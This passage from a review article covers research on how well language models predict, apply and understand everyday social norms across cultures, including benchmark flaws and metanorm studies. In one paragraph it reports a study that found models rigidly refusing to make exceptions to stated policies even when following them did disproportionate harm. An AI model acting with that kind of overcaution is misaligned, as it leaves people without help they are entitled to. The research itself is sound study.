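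Developed societies have more typical norms and wider gaps between their highest and lowest ratings, and both properties make a society easier to predict. This may explain much of the models' greater accuracy in rich countries, which could otherwise be attributed to the larger amount of text those countries produce. Models exaggerate the contrast between good and bad behaviour, spreading their ratings across scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people do, so they make larger errors in societies where average ratings bunch near the middle. Once the researchers allowed for both properties, most of the link between development and accuracy disappeared, and in two models no reliable link remained. But development and wide gaps go together so closely that no analysis of these data can fully separate their effects.

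Careless answers could add to the problem. Participants who click at random pull their society's averages towards the middle of the scale, so a society with many of them would look hard to predict even if the model's predictions matched its actual conventions.

The supplement also reports how much of a society's departure from the world average each model reproduces, where 1 would be all of it. All four models did best on Asian societies, with averages between 0.26 and 0.44, compared with 0.18 to 0.29 for the West, which here includes all of Europe. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, but a model trained mostly on Western text does not seem to be especially good at reproducing how Western societies differ from the rest.

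### Norms twenty years ago

Conventions also change, and old text stays in the training data. Michele Gelfand and colleagues asked about 120 of the same scenarios between 2000 and 2003, in 26 of the same societies. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compares the two surveys and reports small but consistent changes. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies in the main comparison, by an average of 0.56 points. Listening to music on headphones also became more acceptable, by 0.48 points. Although norms generally loosened, flirting became less acceptable by 0.34 points and arguing by 0.31.

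Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate ratings for today and for twenty years earlier. Guessing that every norm had loosened would have given the right direction of change 56% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 65% of the time, GPT-5 52%, Claude Opus 4.6 50% and GPT-5.4 46%.

Much of the models' apparent knowledge of change concerned headphones. Across all scenarios, the correlation between estimated and measured change was .24 for GPT-5 and .23 for Claude. Without the ten headphone scenarios, both correlations were close to zero or slightly below it. Only Gemini kept a moderate correlation, of .35, and it greatly underestimated the size of the changes. Many people have written about the spread of portable music players, but few have written that crying in public now meets with less disapproval. The two surveys used different participants and somewhat different questionnaires,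 so some of the measured change may not be real.

### Etiquette tests from 75 countries

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can apply a country's etiquette to a short story. It takes rules about eating, visiting, gifts and basic manners from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website. GPT-4 turned these rules into 2,633 stories set in 75 countries, with no place names in the text. In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party. This is bad manners in Egypt, where leaving a little food shows appreciation.

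The model classifies the behaviour as acceptable, unacceptable or neither. It gets one of three amounts of help: the rule itself, the country and a general value such as respect for the host's effort, or the country alone. Given the rule, GPT-4 was right 87.6% of the time, compared with 95.6% for people. Given only the country, the best models of 2024 scored between 51% and 56%. Gifts were the hardest topic, since the rules can depend on the colour of the wrapping or the number of flowers.

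The test itself explains much of why newer models seem to have made little progress, according to Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*. Even on a corrected version of the test, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 55.9% and 65.3% when given only the country.

About 30% of the stories have "neither" as their correct answer, because NormAd pairs them with an unrelated rule. In one, Maria greets her host and thanks her before leaving, but the rule is about wearing neat clothes. A model given the rule can tell that it doesn't apply, but a model given only the word "Peru" judges Maria's manners instead, and NormAd marks either verdict as wrong. Gemini got none of these 797 stories right. A model that never answers "neither" can score at most 69.5%, and Gemini came close to that.

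Singh and colleagues also tested the models on only the stories with a relevant rule and made them answer yes or no. Given only the country as context, Gemini wrongly accepted 8% of the violations and wrongly rejected 4% of the acceptable acts, so it was right about 94% of the time. GPT-5.6 was right about 79% of the time, and nearly all its mistakes were accepting violations. It accepted 40% of them, including 19 of the 22 about gifts in Latin America. Gemini accepted one of those 22. The comparison favours Gemini somewhat, because Gemini reasoned before answering and the researchers had switched off GPT-5.6's reasoning.

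The same flaw may explain an odd result in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025), where GPT-5 scored 59% on NormAd when the country wasn't named and 54% when it was. The paper suggests that training as an assistant makes models fall back on Western defaults and respond less to the name of a country. Naming a country might also make a model less likely to answer "neither".

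Gemini's 94% on NormAd is compatible with the weak results in the 90-society study because the two tests require different things. Each NormAd story tests a rule that somebody considered distinctive enough to put in an online guide for visitors, and the model only has to answer yes or no. The 90-society survey covers behaviour that no guide mentions, and a model has to say how much more acceptable it is in one country than in another. A model could know every rule in the Cultural Atlas and still be unable to say whether Algerians or Saudis object more to someone singing in a park.

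Learning guidebook rules may even lead a model to overstate them. *Whose Norms?* (2026), which also uses NormAd, reports that models applied symbolic rules about gifts more strictly than people did.

It has become less clear which regions models do worst on. Rao and colleagues found that the best models of 2024 did better on English-speaking countries than on African and Islamic ones. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) tested five models on conversational style and found an average accuracy of 64% for America and the Netherlands and 49% for India. But when Singh and colleagues gave models only the country, the average was highest for a group of Confucian countries and lowest for Latin America, with English-speaking countries in between.

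Models also have trouble judging which countries a norm applies to. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models about norms from 49 countries, one candidate country at a time. The weakest model assigned about a third of the culture-specific norms to at least one wrong country. Some of these answers may not be errors. For example, the benchmark treats the rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice as Chinese, but people in Japan follow it for the same reason, that it recalls an offering to the dead. *CultureConverse* also lists the rule for Chinese families in Singapore. Conventions spread with migration and religion, so a test that assigns each one to a single country will sometimes mark a correct answer wrong.

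### Models that the survey has not yet tested

The 90-society study tested no model released after the spring of 2026. Eriksson and colleagues used GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 to help prepare their manuscript, but did not test them against the survey. They did not test GPT-5.6 either, so the study has no results to compare with that model's NormAd results.

A newer model would not necessarily do better. GPT-5.4 was slightly less accurate than GPT-5 and compressed the differences between societies more. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced hidden reasoning before every answer, while GPT-5.4 did not and Claude Opus 4.6 ran with its extended thinking off. The two models that reasoned had the highest cross-cultural accuracy before correction for noise. Four models are too few to show that reasoning caused the difference, but running one model with and without reasoning on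 the same scenarios would be an easy way to test this.

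## Whether models apply conventions when nobody asks about them

Most tests of what models know about conventions ask about the convention directly. Delphi was asked to judge wearing an orange shirt to a funeral, and the models in the 90-society study rated one behaviour in one place at a time. People seldom use an assistant that way. They ask for a speech, a shopping list or a menu, and a convention matters only because of who will be there.

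Suppose someone asks an assistant to plan a three-course dinner with drinks for six on Saturday. They mention that Mei is coming straight from work and that she broke out in hives last time after eating peanut satay. Daniel is just home from two years as a Latter-day Saint missionary and may be jet-lagged. The person doesn't ask about food rules, but a good menu leaves out peanuts unless someone has checked with Mei, and it includes something for Daniel other than tiramisu, which contains coffee, a drink Latter-day Saints avoid.

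A model that can correctly answer whether Latter-day Saints drink coffee may still put tiramisu, which contains coffee, on the menu. To leave it off, the model has to recognize that a remark about jet lag also matters for the food, connect the missionary with the coffee rule, and apply that rule to the dessert while planning three courses for six people. It also has to avoid going too far, such as by banning wine for the whole table because of one guest. A bad menu alone doesn't show which step failed, but researchers can find out by giving the model a reminder. If that is enough to correct the menu, the model had already learned the rule.

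### From the user's country to the right unit

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, used units of measurement to test whether models apply the cultural context they infer. Using Celsius is a convention, because Fahrenheit would work just as well, and there is little room to argue about the right answer, as there would be with etiquette.

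Each test is a short conversation about a picture, such as a thermometer marked in both scales. The user incidentally reveals one or two cues to their country, such as the name Antoine and a phone number in the French format, then asks for the temperature. In other conversations, the user asks about distance, speed, room size or price. The users come from ten countries. One task is to name the user's country, and the other is to answer the question. An answer counts as correct if it uses the right unit, even if the number is wrong.

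Without any cue, models almost never identified the country, though they picked the right unit 30% to 60% of the time by chance. One cue raised their accuracy on the country to about 80%, but their accuracy on the unit rose much more slowly. With two cues, they identified the country almost perfectly but were still much less accurate on the unit. People who had lived in those countries chose the right unit 91% of the time.

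The models failed even though the prompt had told them to suit their answers to the user's cultural background. When Miao and colleagues told them to work out the user's background first and then answer, the best model in each family did at least as well on units as on countries. These models could identify the user's country and the units used there, but did not use this information together until given the more specific instruction.

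Even with this instruction, the gap remained sizeable in smaller models. The study covered openly available models of up to 32 billion parameters and one light commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The leading models of late 2026 are much larger, so their gap may be smaller.

The models' defaults were also inconsistent. Without a cue, they mostly named no country, and when they did, it was usually the United States. They gave nearly all prices in dollars but mostly used metric units, which Americans generally don't. The dollar prices could reflect the training text, where "USD" appears about twice as often as all the other currencies in the study combined. Frequency doesn't explain why they gave speeds in metric units, because imperial units of speed were more common in a search of web text.

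### Listing the norms first

If models don't work out which norms apply to a request, a system can add that step. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to list the relevant norms and gave the list to a second, unchanged model that wrote the reply. In their example, a user wants advice about sunscreen, and the second model, given the list, also suggests clothing that suits the local culture.

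The training data came from 610 norms covering 124 countries and regions. For each norm, another model wrote scenes in which someone breaks it. For about half of the norms, it also wrote scenes in which someone follows the norm or has yet to act. The norm-listing model learned to recover the norm from the scene, and its training data included no examples of good replies.

The main test was SafeWorld, a set of 483 questions with a reference norm for each. Coverage is the share of replies that mention at least one matching norm. Faithfulness is the share of a reply's claims about norms that match the reference, averaged over replies. This keeps a model from scoring well just by listing many norms. Qwen3.5-4B wrote all the replies in this table.

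| Help given to the model | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| General reasoning before the reply | 57.6% | 37.7% |
| Further training on good replies | 58.8% | 39.1% |
| Norms listed by the same model | 75.4% | 47.3% |
| Norms listed by a 9-billion-parameter model | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| Norms listed by that model after special training | 76.8% | 53.2% |
| Norms listed by Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3% | 49.4% |

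The fourth row matters most here. Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a relevant norm in about half its replies, and this rose to three-quarters when a copy of the model listed the norms first. The copy had no special training, so the model must have already learned many norms that it left out of its ordinary replies. General reasoning helped much less. This fits the units experiment, where models also did best when told exactly which step to take.

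The special training added less, raising the larger model's coverage by 4 points and its faithfulness by 10. When two people scored replies to 50 of the questions, they found coverage of 73% with the specially trained model and 75% with the same model given three worked examples instead, a difference well within the margin of error. People could therefore get most of the benefit by asking an ordinary model for the relevant norms before asking for the reply.

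Results were weaker on another set of questions, CultureBank. The trained model's lists raised faithfulness from 17.2% to 28.1% but hardly changed coverage. Lists from the untrained models lowered coverage, partly because a failed list counted as zero there. The benefit on SafeWorld also tended to shrink as the model writing the reply got larger. Zhang and colleagues warn that a mistaken norm can end up in the reply because the list includes no measure of confidence. Under their scoring, a reply also gets credit for mentioning a norm whether or not the user wanted to hear about it, and someone who only asked about sunscreen may find the clothing advice presumptuous.

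### Norms between people and norms for the assistant

An assistant can get conventions wrong both in what it advises and in how it talks. It would mislead Daniel's host about a norm between people if it told her to serve coffee, and it might break a norm of conversation itself if it asked her what she earns. *Cultural Compass* (January 2026) distinguishes norms that apply only between people, such as tipping waiters, from those that also apply to chatbots, such as a Canadian rule against raising someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited. The casual tone that *SCENE* found in models' group chats would also be a breach by the assistant itself.

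The researchers took their norms from NormAd and wrote 40 prompts for each. The prompts asked for a recommendation, an opinion, a piece of writing or an explanation, and half of them named the country. Some required the model to respect the norm, some pushed it to break the norm, and some were unrelated to it. One language model then identified the norms relevant to each prompt, and another judged whether the reply had broken them.

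| Model | Norms between people, country not named | Norms between people, country named | Norms for the assistant, country not named | Norms for the assistant, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

When the country was named, Gemini broke fewer norms between people, GPT-4o broke as many as before, and Claude broke slightly more. Naming it also didn't noticeably improve how the models themselves behaved towards the user. These results give little support to the idea that models broke norms mainly because they hadn't worked out the country. All three broke fewer norms from Western countries such as Sweden and New Zealand than from China and South Korea, which may partly reflect weak knowledge of cultural differences.

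These rates don't show how often people meet such breaches in ordinary use, because the researchers designed some prompts to provoke them. No human experts checked the judging model's verdicts, and all three models date from early 2025 or before. The distinction between the two kinds of norm will probably remain useful after these rates are out of date, because a developer could improve the assistant's own manners without improving its advice, and a single score wouldn't show the difference.

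### Advice on real dilemmas

Prompts written from a list of norms tend to hint at the norm that inspired them. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, avoided this by using dilemmas that listeners had sent to *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme in which a panel of usually three guests discusses what the listener should do. In one dilemma, a woman has learned that her partner still meets his ex-girlfriend and mentions it only when she asks. The team gave models 3,023 of these dilemmas in Danish, each ending in a plain request for advice. They left out anything that would make the prompt look like a test, because that may change how models answer.

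Software extracted the separate suggestions from each reply and from the panel's discussion, and noted whether the speaker advised or discouraged each one. It then matched suggestions that described the same action under the same conditions. From the matches the team calculated two scores:

stated agreement = matching suggestions with the same advice / all suggestions from both sides

explicit agreement = matching suggestions with the same advice / all matching suggestions

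Suppose the panel and the model make eight suggestions each. Five match, but on one of those five the panel's suggestion is in favour and the model's is against. Stated agreement is 4/16, or 0.25, and explicit agreement is 4/5, or 0.8. The average of the two is 0.525.

Most models' averages were close to that. Mistral Small 3.2 came first with 0.568, clearly ahead of Gemma 3 27B (0.522), GPT-5 (0.521) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.516), which were too close together to rank. Odin Large, from a Danish company, came last with 0.484. Agreement was highest on disputes about sleep, neighbours, shared homes, changes of name and plant-based diets.

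The ranking partly measures brevity, so it doesn't show that small models understand Danes better. If the model in the example added eight more suggestions that the panel never mentioned, its average would fall from 0.525 to 0.483, even if all eight were sensible. Mistral Small gave short replies with phrases like "you could consider", while a larger model from the same family produced long lists of instructions. Rewarding brevity is somewhat fair, since in Denmark, as elsewhere, it would seem odd for a friend to answer a question about an ex-girlfriend with a numbered list.

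The formula also makes the scores look low. If each suggestion can match only one on the other side, two identical sets of advice get a stated agreement of 0.5 and an average of 0.75. The natural comparison would be a second panel's score on the same dilemmas. Even then, three well-known guests on an entertainment programme are a narrower standard than a survey. Kostiuk and colleagues acknowledge that guests speaking in public may avoid controversial views.

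### Allergies, remembered diets and weekly meal plans

In an example from *MemEvoBench* (2026), a user is hosting dinner for a few coworkers, none of whom mentioned food restrictions when invited. The assistant approves the usual menu on the grounds that colleagues typically speak up about their dietary needs. The benchmark lists this as a safety error because an absence of complaints doesn't show that the food is safe. The assistant relies on a social norm that guests should speak up to answer a question about allergens, when it should tell the host to ask them.

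Sometimes users give the relevant information only indirectly. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) includes conversations in which a user reveals a preference only through a choice, such as picking a salad bar with gluten-free dishes over an Italian restaurant known for its pasta. In other conversations, the user mentions the preference in one short sentence while discussing something else, much as the dinner host mentions the satay.

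Many assistants now also store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. An assistant can fail by ignoring a relevant fact or by bringing up an irrelevant one. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for both faults. In 100 cases a good reply had to use stored facts, and in another 200 the facts came from a different part of the user's life and the reply should have left them out.

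| Model | Failed to use relevant facts fully | Let irrelevant facts affect the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59% | 59% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the team searched for cases that models would get wrong and, for irrelevant facts, counted a failure if any of three replies went wrong. The differences between models are still informative. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained and missed relevant facts in nearly a quarter of the cases, while Gemini 3 Pro used almost everything, relevant or not. Llama 4 Maverick did badly on both measures, so a model's errors don't all come from using facts too readily or too cautiously.

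One recurring error was applying the user's own traits to somebody else. For example, a vegetarian who asks what to cook for her father's birthday might get a menu that suits her but not him. A hospitable host considers the guest's dietary rules, but an assistant that knows only the host's rules may apply those instead.

Pulipaka and colleagues tried filtering the stored facts so that the model saw only those similar in meaning to the question. Under the strictest filter, irrelevant facts no longer affected any replies, but models failed to use relevant ones 97% of the time, up from 20%. The filter may have removed facts like Daniel's missionary service in the dinner request, which has little obvious similarity to a question about dessert and is connected to it only by the coffee rule. Telling models to sort facts into directly relevant, relevant to the context and irrelevant gave a better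 balance.

Even a model that knows every restriction may fail to satisfy them all at once. *Can Personal Requirements Become Supervision for Planning?* (2026) asked 13 models for week-long menus for people with several chronic conditions, whose illnesses and medicines each restrict what they can eat. Fewer than 3% of the complete plans passed. For GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the newest models tested, no more than 8% passed, even with the rules written out, more reasoning or extra tools.

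A plan fails if any part of it fails, so the pass rate can be low even when most meals are right. If each of a week's 21 meals has an independent 85% chance of being right, only about 3% of weekly plans will have every meal right. But one wrong meal can be serious for someone whose medicine reacts badly with a particular food.

Stating the rules hardly helped here, unlike with measurement units. Noura, a system that turns the person's requirements into checks a program can run, did help. The program adjusts portions, checks the whole week and returns the plan to the model for revision. For 4,993 people whose profiles weren't used in training, 24.0% of Qwen3-14B's plans passed with these checks, and 72.5% passed after further training. The rules in the test are prudential and fairly exact, but nobody has an equally exact check for whether a dessert will make a guest feel awkward.

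A model can also follow a rule without being able to report it. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) therefore scores these abilities separately across 100 dishes. It first checks whether a model trained to avoid certain ingredients leaves them out, and then whether the model can name them. A guest with an allergy needs a kitchen both to leave out the ingredient and to tell her so, because she has to decide whether to trust the food.

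### Learning a local rule from people's reactions

*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) tests whether models can learn local norms over a series of conversations with another model. The first model tries to get the second to agree to something. The second plays a person from China, France, Japan, New Zealand or Saudi Arabia who won't agree unless the first follows a local norm, and it must not explain the norm. Afterwards a judge scores the first model 1 for following the norm, 0 for partly following it and −1 for breaking it.

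The first model goes through the same scenarios three times. In the most successful version, it receives its score after each conversation, writes down the norm it thinks was involved, and gets its notes back when a similar scenario comes up. One note might be to offer a business card with both hands. All six models in the study improved, by 0.10 to 0.22 points on average. Gemma 4 E4B did best, rising from 0.13 to 0.34. Revising the notes during the conversation worked less well, and the two Llama models did worse than with no notes, perhaps because a single turn is weak evidence of a norm.

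Most of the improvement came by the second time a model saw a scenario. Some of it must have been memory, since the notes given back to the model always included its notes from the same scenario. On new scenarios, the two models tested gained 0.12 and 0.06 points. In a small trial with 15 reversed norms, such as showing respect to children instead of to seniors, Gemma 4 E4B rose from −0.42 to −0.03. It no longer broke the rules most of the time, but it was far from mastering them.

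Liu and colleagues also found signs of a gap between inferring a norm and following it. In the Gemma family, the smaller model's notes resembled the true norms about as closely as the larger model's did, yet the larger model behaved better, scoring 0.34 against 0.16. This pattern didn't hold in the Qwen family, where the smaller model did at least as well as the larger one. Models scored highest in New Zealand, where their notes were among the least accurate, and poorly in China, where their notes were among the most accurate. Perhaps a model's ordinary politeness is already close to what New Zealanders expect. The measure of resemblance is crude, because software compares the general meaning of two texts. All six models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading assistants.

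Stronger models took a similar test with invented rules. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or post office, where a hidden rule might require people to queue in a zigzag or leave by a particular door. A red cross appears over anyone who breaks the rule. After 200 steps of watching and acting, the newcomer has to complete errands without breaking the rule once.

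Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3% of the episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. People reached 88%, but that figure uses the best performance observed on each rule, so it overstates how well people typically do. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule, not obeying it. In the units experiment, by contrast, models easily inferred the user's country but then failed to act on it.

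The models learned mostly from their own breaches, less from others' breaches, and hardly at all from seeing correct behaviour. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol's working rule was that nobody could move close to a member of another group. It saw 173 such moves go unpunished, but dropped the rule only after it was penalised itself. Human participants said they learned mainly by watching others, or by both watching others and making their own mistakes.

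Training a small model on some of the rules raised its success on new ones from 0% to 13.7%, but it didn't learn noticeably more from other people's behaviour. Real groups' conventions are harder to learn in some ways because disapproval is seldom as clear as a red cross, though it helps that most have some connection with things a model has read about.

### Reading a convention from a scene

A robot or a pair of camera glasses can't count on a written description of the situation. It has to recognise that people are queueing, or that a room has fallen silent, before it can use any knowledge of conventions. In 2025, Garcia and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared people with more than 350 models, using three-second clips of people doing things alone or together. Image and video models predicted people's ratings of the physical scene well but their ratings of the social interaction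 poorly. Language models did better on the interaction, but they had the advantage of captions written by people.

Some of the weakness may come from how researchers process the clips. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025), which uses the same set of vision models, describes taking seven frames from each clip, running a still-image model on each one and averaging the results. The average doesn't record the order of the frames, so someone offering a plate and someone taking it away could look much the same. Most of these models were also built to recognise objects and actions rather than answer questions, so they are a different kind of system from current assistants that accept video. The comparison tested social perception, which is needed for following conventions but is not the same thing.

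*EgoNormia* (2025) tested models on norms directly, using video filmed from the point of view of the person who has to act. The best models of early 2025 did worse than people. They usually identified what was in the video, but misjudged what was sensible to do or which of several norms should take priority. Looking up related norms before answering improved their results, as listing norms did in *NORMCRAFT*. The models had no sound, which put them at a disadvantage because a quiet room and a noisy one can look alike.

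More recent evidence suggests that much of the difficulty for some small models is still in interpreting pictures. *NormViz* (2026) tested 21 models on pictures of norms from 16 countries. One of the smallest, InternVL 2B, scored 13.4% on the benchmark's main measure with the picture alone and 19.8% when it also had a written description. It scored 33.7% with the description alone, so adding the picture made its answers worse. Another small model, Molmo 2 8B, rose from 5.0% to 30.1% with descriptions. Even the higher scores are low, so interpreting pictures better would not be enough.

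A model that correctly answers a question about a video may still act differently when it has a task to complete. *NormAct* (2026) gives a simulated robot an ordinary task that it can complete either by respecting a norm, such as waiting, asking permission or using a pedestrian crossing, or by ignoring the norm and taking a shorter way. It runs the scene first without mentioning the norm and then with a hint, which shows whether a robot that ignored the norm didn't know it or only needed reminding. *NoRA* (2026) also varies the instructions. It shows 12 models about five seconds of first-person video and asks what they would do next, either with no further instructions, with a request to think step by step, or with a request for the facts and reasons behind the action. The first version is closest to ordinary use, since people in everyday situations won't ask a robot to explain its reasons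 before it acts.

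## Whether models understand the conventions they report

Asking a model for its reasons doesn't settle whether it understands a convention. Etiquette guides include both the rule that mourners wear dark clothes and the reason for it, so a model could repeat both without being able to do anything else with them. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, meaning that it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data.

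Understanding is easier to test when divided into separate abilities. The table lists five and applies each to funeral dress.

| Ability | A test with funeral dress | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Giving stable verdicts | Describe the same bright orange shirt in several ways | The same verdict each time, until the shirt itself changes |
| Knowing the rule's purpose | Ask about a black dress covered in sequins | It is the right colour but still draws attention away from the dead |
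| Seeing which exceptions serve the purpose | One family asks for orange, the dead woman's favourite colour; elsewhere, a guest finds black dull | Orange is right in the first case and wrong in the second |
| Knowing how others will react | Ask who will say something to the man in orange | His sister might; a stranger probably won't |
| Grasping a new convention | In an invented village, mourners greet only people with a blue thread on their wrist, and one mourner also wears a tall hat | Wear the thread and ignore the hat |

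A model could have only some of these abilities. None of them requires feelings, so the tests won't satisfy anyone who thinks that understanding a funeral requires having grieved at one. It is still sensible to compare models with people, who don't always pass these tests either.

### Mimicry or knowledge

In their first response to Delphi, Talat and colleagues argue that it mimics human judgements. They describe its training as estimating p(*j* | *s*), the probability that a person will give judgement *j* about situation *s*. Even a perfect estimate would only reproduce a poll of the people who supplied the data. They also cite other critics who argue that large language models in general mimic without understanding.

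Talat and colleagues also recall a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close to the true weight. Averaging worked because the ox's weight didn't depend on what people thought, and Talat and colleagues deny that morality has a measurable answer of this kind. But a poll can settle most questions of etiquette, so a model that mimics the population will usually be right about funeral dress. Mimicry is a weaker explanation when a model is right about a case that the population never judged.

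In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, by contrast, Strimling and colleagues argue that their models' success with the 555 American scenarios shows that statistical learning from language can produce sophisticated knowledge of norms. They count this against strong theories of embodied cognition, which hold that people need direct experience of social situations to understand them. Moderate versions are compatible with this result, since text can pass on other people's experience. The paper also concedes that predicting an average is different from human-like social understanding, and suggests that the models' shared errors may mark a limit of learning from patterns in text.

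Both sides can accept that models judge familiar cases correctly, so new cases are better evidence. If a model correctly applied a convention that appears nowhere in its training text, that would be evidence against mimicry, especially if the model also ignored habits that the group doesn't enforce. If models kept failing on well-documented conventions whenever a few words changed the meaning, that would weaken the case that they know the conventions, because a lack of information couldn't explain the failures.

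Either side can also explain away unfavorable results too easily, since a critic can dismiss any success as copied from some unknown text and a defender can blame any failure on the prompt. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends tests that challenge the individual steps of a model's argument, on the grounds that a model that is only imitating an argument should fail at those steps.

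### Whether verdicts survive rewording

Delphi failed this test when it approved of torturing a cat "if others don't see it". Newer models are much more consistent. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five families of models gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine out of ten scenarios, with or without extended reasoning, though ten scenarios are too few to establish a precise rate.

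In a much larger test, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) collected 129,156 judgements of everyday dilemmas from four models. Changing the surface wording reversed 7.5% of verdicts. That is within the range of chance variation, because repeating the same text changed the verdict in 4% to 13% of cases. Retelling the same conflict from a different point of view reversed 24.3% of verdicts.

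The second figure doesn't clearly show a fault. A guest describing his own orange shirt may leave out details his sister would stress, and a listener could reasonably consider who is talking. People's verdicts also depend on presentation. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently when they read them as text than when they acted in virtual reality. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) treats too much stability as a warning sign, because the 13 models it tested were more consistent across dilemmas than people normally are.

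It is also easy to make a model's verdicts more stable without improving its judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards for its own moral arguments. Swapping the order of the options reversed its verdict in 14.3% of pairs of ambiguous scenarios before training and 6.6% afterwards. But it sided with the narrator about as often as before (44.0% of the time, down from 45.3%). Adding four arbitrary examples to the original model's prompt reduced reversals even more, to 4.3%, but made it slightly more likely to side with the narrator.

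A model should also change its verdict when a small change in wording alters what happened. For example, "she wore orange to her aunt's funeral" describes a breach of convention, but adding "as her aunt had asked" means it no longer does. GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had earlier correlated at .95 with people's ratings. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) proposes to test that match by changing a scenario's meaning while keeping most of its words, and predicts that people's ratings will change more than models' ratings. Schröder and colleagues found a weaker match with reworded scenarios, which fits this prediction.

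### The purpose of a rule and its exceptions

A model can repeat the purpose of a rule it has read about, so a better test is to give it a purpose and see whether it can work out what to do. One part of *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, October 2026) comes close to this. The study gave three fairly small models a situation, such as a colleague presenting a project plan with several errors, and a value, such as avoiding offence. The value implies pointing out the errors indirectly, but the models were not given that rule.

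Given two options, the models chose the one that fitted the norm 82% to 94% of the time. When they wrote their own advice, it fitted the norm only 61% to 75% of the time. They were better at recognising behaviour that serves a value than at suggesting it. Choosing is also easier than it looks, because one option may obviously echo the value.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* also reports that some models justified their choices with high-minded principles that the choices didn't meet. A model might likewise explain that sober dress keeps attention on the dead, then recommend the sequinned dress because it is black. That dress would follow the letter of the rule but break its spirit, a distinction that *Blind Refusal* (2026) uses to classify breaches of rules. Wearing orange to the aunt's funeral breaks only the letter. *Blind Refusal* lists three ways this can happen: the rule didn't foresee the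 situation, the person knows something the rule's makers didn't, or the wording is misleading. The aunt's request is an example of the first.

Models have been too strict about exceptions, at least when following stated policies. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) found that models from four developers refused to depart from a policy far more often than 303 people did, even when following it would do disproportionate harm. People became more willing to make an exception as it became less severe. Gemini models were the most flexible. The models tested are older, and a written policy invites more obedience than an unwritten custom, so models may be less rigid about clothes.

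Some conventions have no purpose. *Blind Refusal* gives the example of someone who wears white after Labor Day, breaking an American fashion rule that has no practical basis. The best answer to "what is it for?" is "nothing much", and a model that invents a deep reason for the rule does worse than a person who offers none.

### How others react to a breach

A metanorm is an expectation about how people should respond when someone breaks a norm. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NormReact, a dataset for testing whether models know these expectations. It contains male and female versions of each of 450 everyday breaches from Social Chemistry, such as a man wearing his friend's and brother's underwear. At least three of the 871 raters judged each scenario. The study covers only American society.

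The raters said how the person who broke the norm and the observers would feel, choosing among shame, guilt, embarrassment, anger, contempt, disgust, pride and compassion. They also said what observers would and should do. The options included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person, telling an authority and offering praise. The raters answered separately for family and close friends, for coworkers and acquaintances, and for strangers. The table shows how often they expected two kinds of response.

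| Observer | Confront the person | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Family or close friend | 35% | 22% |
| Coworker or acquaintance | 12.5% | 38% |
| Stranger | 8% | 60% |

The raters expected strangers to feel the most hostility, even though strangers do the least. Anger, contempt and disgust made up 65% of the emotions expected of strangers and 47% of those expected of close relations. People seem to think that disapproval alone doesn't entitle anyone to intervene. The raters also expected observers to gossip but said that observers shouldn't.

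This pattern suggests that the orange-clad man's sister might take him aside, a colleague might mention his clothes to someone else later, and a stranger in the next pew would disapprove in silence. His sister might also feel ashamed on his behalf. Shame or guilt made up about 19% of the emotions that raters expected close relations to feel.

Rai and colleagues gave the same questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller open models. All six predicted harsher reactions than the raters did, with more gossip and verbal confrontation. The open models overestimated gossip among coworkers and acquaintances by up to 66%. They also predicted too much anger and disgust, while the three commercial models predicted too much contempt from acquaintances and strangers. Predictions of shame or guilt in close relations came to only 4% to 11%, so the models mostly missed reactions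 like that of the sister who is embarrassed for her brother.

When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models' answers shifted from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. However, the commercial models and one open model predicted more inaction from strangers, so they had learned part of the pattern.

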